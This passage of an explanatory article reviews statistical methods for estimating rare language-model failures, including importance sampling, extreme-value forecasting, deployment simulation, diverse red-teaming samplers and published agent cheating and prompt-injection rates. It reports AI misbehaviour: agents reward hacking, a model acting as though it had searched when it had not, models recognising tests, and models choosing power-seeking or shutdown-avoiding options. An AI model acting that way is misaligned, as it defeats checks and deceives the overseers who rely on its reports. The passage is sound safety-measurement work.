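If engineers can calculate the first factor, they need to sample only outside A. In the two-corner example, A is the set where x1 is below 3, and it is easy to prove that no run there fails. A run falls outside A with probability 0.00135, and 0.27 per cent of the runs outside A fail. Naive Monte Carlo then takes about 37,000 runs to reach a relative error of 10 per cent, compared with 27 million without the proof.

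In a real system, the region outside A may be hard to describe or sample. The proof must also apply to the software in the aircraft or car, because a failure left out of a simplified model would be missing from both the proof and the samples.

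## Does the argument hold for language models?

Much of the argument holds for language models. Developers can record how people use a model, so they can sample from P0 more directly than driverless car makers can. But a model that answers billions of queries can fail many times even when p is tiny, and some users want it to fail.

### Prompts as disturbances

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token and usually draws one at random, favouring high scores. The disturbances X are the prompt and these random draws. An *agent* is a language model that can use tools, for example to search the web or edit files, and its disturbances also include whatever the tools return. P0 describes expected use, and a failure is a harmful answer or action. A second model often judges whether an answer is harmful,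 so its mistakes cause errors in p.

Some of the earlier methods are hard to apply to language models. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way sensor errors can, so there is no obvious way to measure the distance to the nearest failure and no gradient for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to follow. P0 also changes as people find new uses for a model. It includes prompts from attackers, who change them when developers fix a weakness, so part of P0 depends on the system under test.

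### One failure in ten million

Suppose a model fails on average once in ten million queries. A test of 100,000 queries has a 99 per cent chance of finding no failures, but a billion queries after deployment will produce about 100. If the test finds no failures, developers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁵, which would allow up to 30,000 failures in a billion queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after deployment.

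Whether 100 failures matter depends on the harm. A model that gives 100 rude replies is doing very well, but even one set of working instructions for a weapon may be too many. For harms that severe, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one failure in n queries, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failure on each query. Keeping this below 1 per cent over a billion queries requires p to be below about 10⁻¹¹. At that scale, asking how often a model fails is almost the same as asking whether it can fail at all in ordinary use.

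### Estimating the probability of one token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways of estimating such small probabilities in three small models. They counted a run as a "failure" if the model output one chosen token. The models always output their highest-scoring token, so only the input varied. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as English words or Python code.

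For each model and kind of input, Wu and Hilton estimated reference probabilities from 4.3 billion random inputs. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs. The rarest targets appeared about four times in the reference runs, so their reference probabilities are uncertain by about half.

The first approach was importance sampling. Wu and Hilton sampled inputs so that tokens that raised the target's score appeared more often, then reweighted the results. One version treated each position in the input separately, and another used a Markov chain to find combinations of tokens that together raised the score.

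The second approach extrapolates from *activations*, the numbers inside the network, without looking for a failing input. The main version has four steps:

1. Run the model on random inputs and record the activations just before it scores the tokens.
2. Rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then find the shortest vector that would produce the target token.
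3. Split each recorded activation into a part along that direction and a remainder.
4. Combine every first part with every remainder, and report the share of combinations that produce the target.

Step 2 finds a point inside the network equivalent to the design point in the first-order reliability method. Step 4 turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is accurate only if the two parts are independent, but the rescaling guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

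Both forms of importance sampling did better than extrapolation, which did better than naive Monte Carlo. But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause failures, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They hope extrapolation will eventually help with a model that behaves well in training and badly only when it detects real use.

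The comparison also depended on how estimates of zero were handled. Its scoring rule is undefined at zero, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test with a rule that accepts zeros. Importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest targets and returned exactly zero, which is the most dangerous wrong answer in a safety test.

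Parulekar and Liu's method applies adaptive multilevel splitting to the activations, which vary continuously, unlike text. It did better than the older extrapolation method on two of the three models, and about the same on the third, when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The older method did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate, so an engineer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it despite its lower accuracy. The new method also depends on a fitted distribution of activations, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

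All of this concerns single tokens from tiny models, and developers could simply block a dangerous token. But harmful answers are usually much longer, and many different wordings can do the same harm.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The same query can produce a safe answer many times and then a harmful one, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that its answer is harmful. This gives each query a graded score, even if no answer in the test was harmful. The average of these probabilities over P0 is p.

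Their method predicts the highest elicitation probability among n queries from a much smaller test of m queries:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability e of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log e).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, extend it to a share of 1/n, and convert the score there back to a probability.

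The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. With invented numbers, suppose the line gives a highest probability of 10⁻⁶ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under this rule it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
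|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 0.065 |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably produce no harmful answers here, but a million queries would probably include one query with about a 6 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer. That query is the worst case among queries drawn from P0, so it avoids the earlier objection that worst-case searches find things that would never happen.

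Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and measured the probability of a specific harmful answer from several Claude models. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by far more. These large misses involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

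The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

They also forecast whether a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, across 100,000 sets of developer instructions. The average error in the highest probability of a bad option was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But forecasts are most useful when no instructions in the test made the bad option more likely than not, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

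The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they don't allow for new uses or for attackers who adapt. They would also miss a failure that only one unusual phrase triggers, if ordinary queries gave no hint of it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, which is far fewer than billions of queries.

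### Asking again and rewording the question

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces it with importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately less safe version of each model. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴.

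They first showed why a single answer per request is misleading. They tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests and compared the results for one answer per request with those for 10,000. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6 to 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 1.0 to 27 per cent for Phi-4. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers per request.

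Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also change the probability enormously. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.19 in the most harmful of 25 rewordings. If users chose equally among all 26 versions, the average would be at least 0.007, thousands of times the original estimate. An accurate probability for one wording can therefore be almost useless as an estimate of p. (The smallest estimates are also hard to verify, because the direct samples contained only 10,000 answers.)

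Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risks among the other 70 per cent, with good results. The split was random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both groups. Forecasting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

### Replaying real conversations

The closest thing to sampling from P0 for a widely used model is *deployment simulation*, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, developed at OpenAI. It has five steps:

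1. Draw random conversations that users had with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that as the forecast.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They compared deployment simulation with a test from OpenAI's *system cards*, the documents that describe a new model's safety testing. That test uses real prompts chosen because they caused misbehaviour in the past. Where the true rate of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the chosen prompts. This is good evidence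 for the main argument, because both methods used real conversations and differed mainly in whether those conversations had been selected for difficulty.

The estimated rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as deployment simulation. Deployment simulation did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially, but nobody knows before release which kinds those will be.

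The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error from using older conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. In this study, the simulator was a larger source of error than P0, although rates of misbehaviour also varied considerably from week to week.

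Unlike the crosswalk car, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. Real conversations also help with this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

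Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change what the tools return, and letting an untested agent loose on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues gave another model access to the original conversation and code and had it imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. When a model was shown a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

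Williams and colleagues suggest adding importance sampling to find failures as rare as one in ten million, but they still want separate stress tests for catastrophic failures. They also propose using system cards to publish the forecasts and how accurate they turned out to be.

Outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore tried using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate for such old conversations, but WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may work less well for other companies' models.

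### Varied attack prompts and safety training

Developers also *red-team* language models by searching for prompts that cause harmful answers, and then train the models to refuse those prompts. A program that only maximises a harm score tends to settle on one prompt, as searches did in the driving experiments. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, instead trained a program to generate each prompt with probability proportional to a score. The score combines how harmful the answers are with how natural the prompt looks.

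This resembles sampling in proportion to P0 times harm, except that a general model of natural text replaces real users. The prompts are varied and readable, but they don't show how often each kind of failure would occur.

One of the score-maximising programs produced almost identical prompts. They worked 98 per cent of the time on the model it had trained against, but never on nine of ten other models. The varied prompts worked 85 per cent of the time on the original model and between 23 and 77 per cent of the time on the others.

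Lee and colleagues then trained copies of the same model, each to refuse 1,024 prompts from a different method. The copy trained on varied prompts best resisted attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods, while the other copies remained vulnerable to the varied prompts. Scores on six general tests hardly changed. This is close to the experiment missing from the research on driving, because copies of one system were trained on equal numbers of either varied or nearly identical failures. But it measured resistance to generated attacks, not the probability of failure in ordinary use.

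*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) improves the training of such samplers. About 93 per cent of its 1,024 prompts worked, and they formed 134 distinct groups. With a standard score-maximising program, 92 per cent worked, but the prompts formed only three groups. As with adaptive stress testing on the lunar lander, the success rate alone would not have shown this difference.

The new sampler's prompts still worked 22.5 per cent of the time on a model trained to refuse an older sampler's prompts. When a model was trained to refuse the new sampler's prompts, the older sampler's prompts worked only 0.03 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the new sampler has wider coverage than the older one. But the study didn't train a model on the score-maximising program's prompts, so it didn't test sampling against maximising in the same way.

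*Active Attacks* (2025) repeatedly retrains the target model so that the attacking program has to search for remaining weaknesses. It reports a more than 400-fold improvement in success rate against models trained on other methods' attacks. The earlier method must therefore have succeeded less than 0.25 per cent of the time, so the underlying rates may be less dramatic than the ratio suggests. But the approach makes sense for the same reason that engineers need new failure samples after each repair to a car.

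### Cheating rates over chosen scenarios

Companies now publish failure rates for agents. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan released results for *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a loophole to pass a check without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least across 25 scenarios, at 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

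These differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model, but the rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Gray Swan chose scenarios that give agents an opportunity to cheat, and many ordinary tasks offer none. An agent that takes 4.1 per cent of its opportunities would cheat on about 1 task in 240 if one task in ten offered an opportunity, and on about 1 in 24,000 if only one in 1,000 did.

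The choice of scenarios can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a test gives equal weight to two scenarios, one of which is much more common in real work:

| | Share of real opportunities | Model A cheats | Model B cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common scenario | 99% | 10% | 0% |
| Rare scenario | 1% | 0% | 60% |
| Average in the test | | 5% | 30% |
| Rate in real work | | 9.9% | 0.6% |

Model A looks six times better in the test but cheats about 16 times as often in real work. An average also doesn't show how the failures are spread across scenarios. An agent with an average rate of 0.8 per cent over 25 equally weighted scenarios could cheat 20 per cent of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24.

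CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, shows how much the choice matters. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating rate of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, almost three times its rate in Gray Swan's scenarios. That was the lowest rate on CheatBench, where the next model had 39 per cent, but four OpenAI models did better than Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's test. The two tests may not have covered the same models, but neither rate can be treated as Opus 5.5's overall probability of cheating.

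Gray Swan argues that the target rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent met 20 a day and they resembled the test scenarios, a rate of 4.1 per cent would give a 57 per cent chance of cheating at least once that day. Even a rate of 0.8 per cent would give a 15 per cent chance.

Gray Swan also measured *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The success rate within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3 per cent against Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent against an open-weight Nvidia model. If every attack were independent and equally likely to work, a rate of 2.3 per cent within 15 attacks would rise to 79 per cent within 1,000. Real attacks are not independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each one, so the measured rate is an even weaker guide to real use than the cheating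 rates are.

As with driving scenarios, estimating p would require weighting each rate by how often that kind of opportunity arises in real work. Companies that run agents could count these opportunities from records they already have, but the published rankings don't include these weights.
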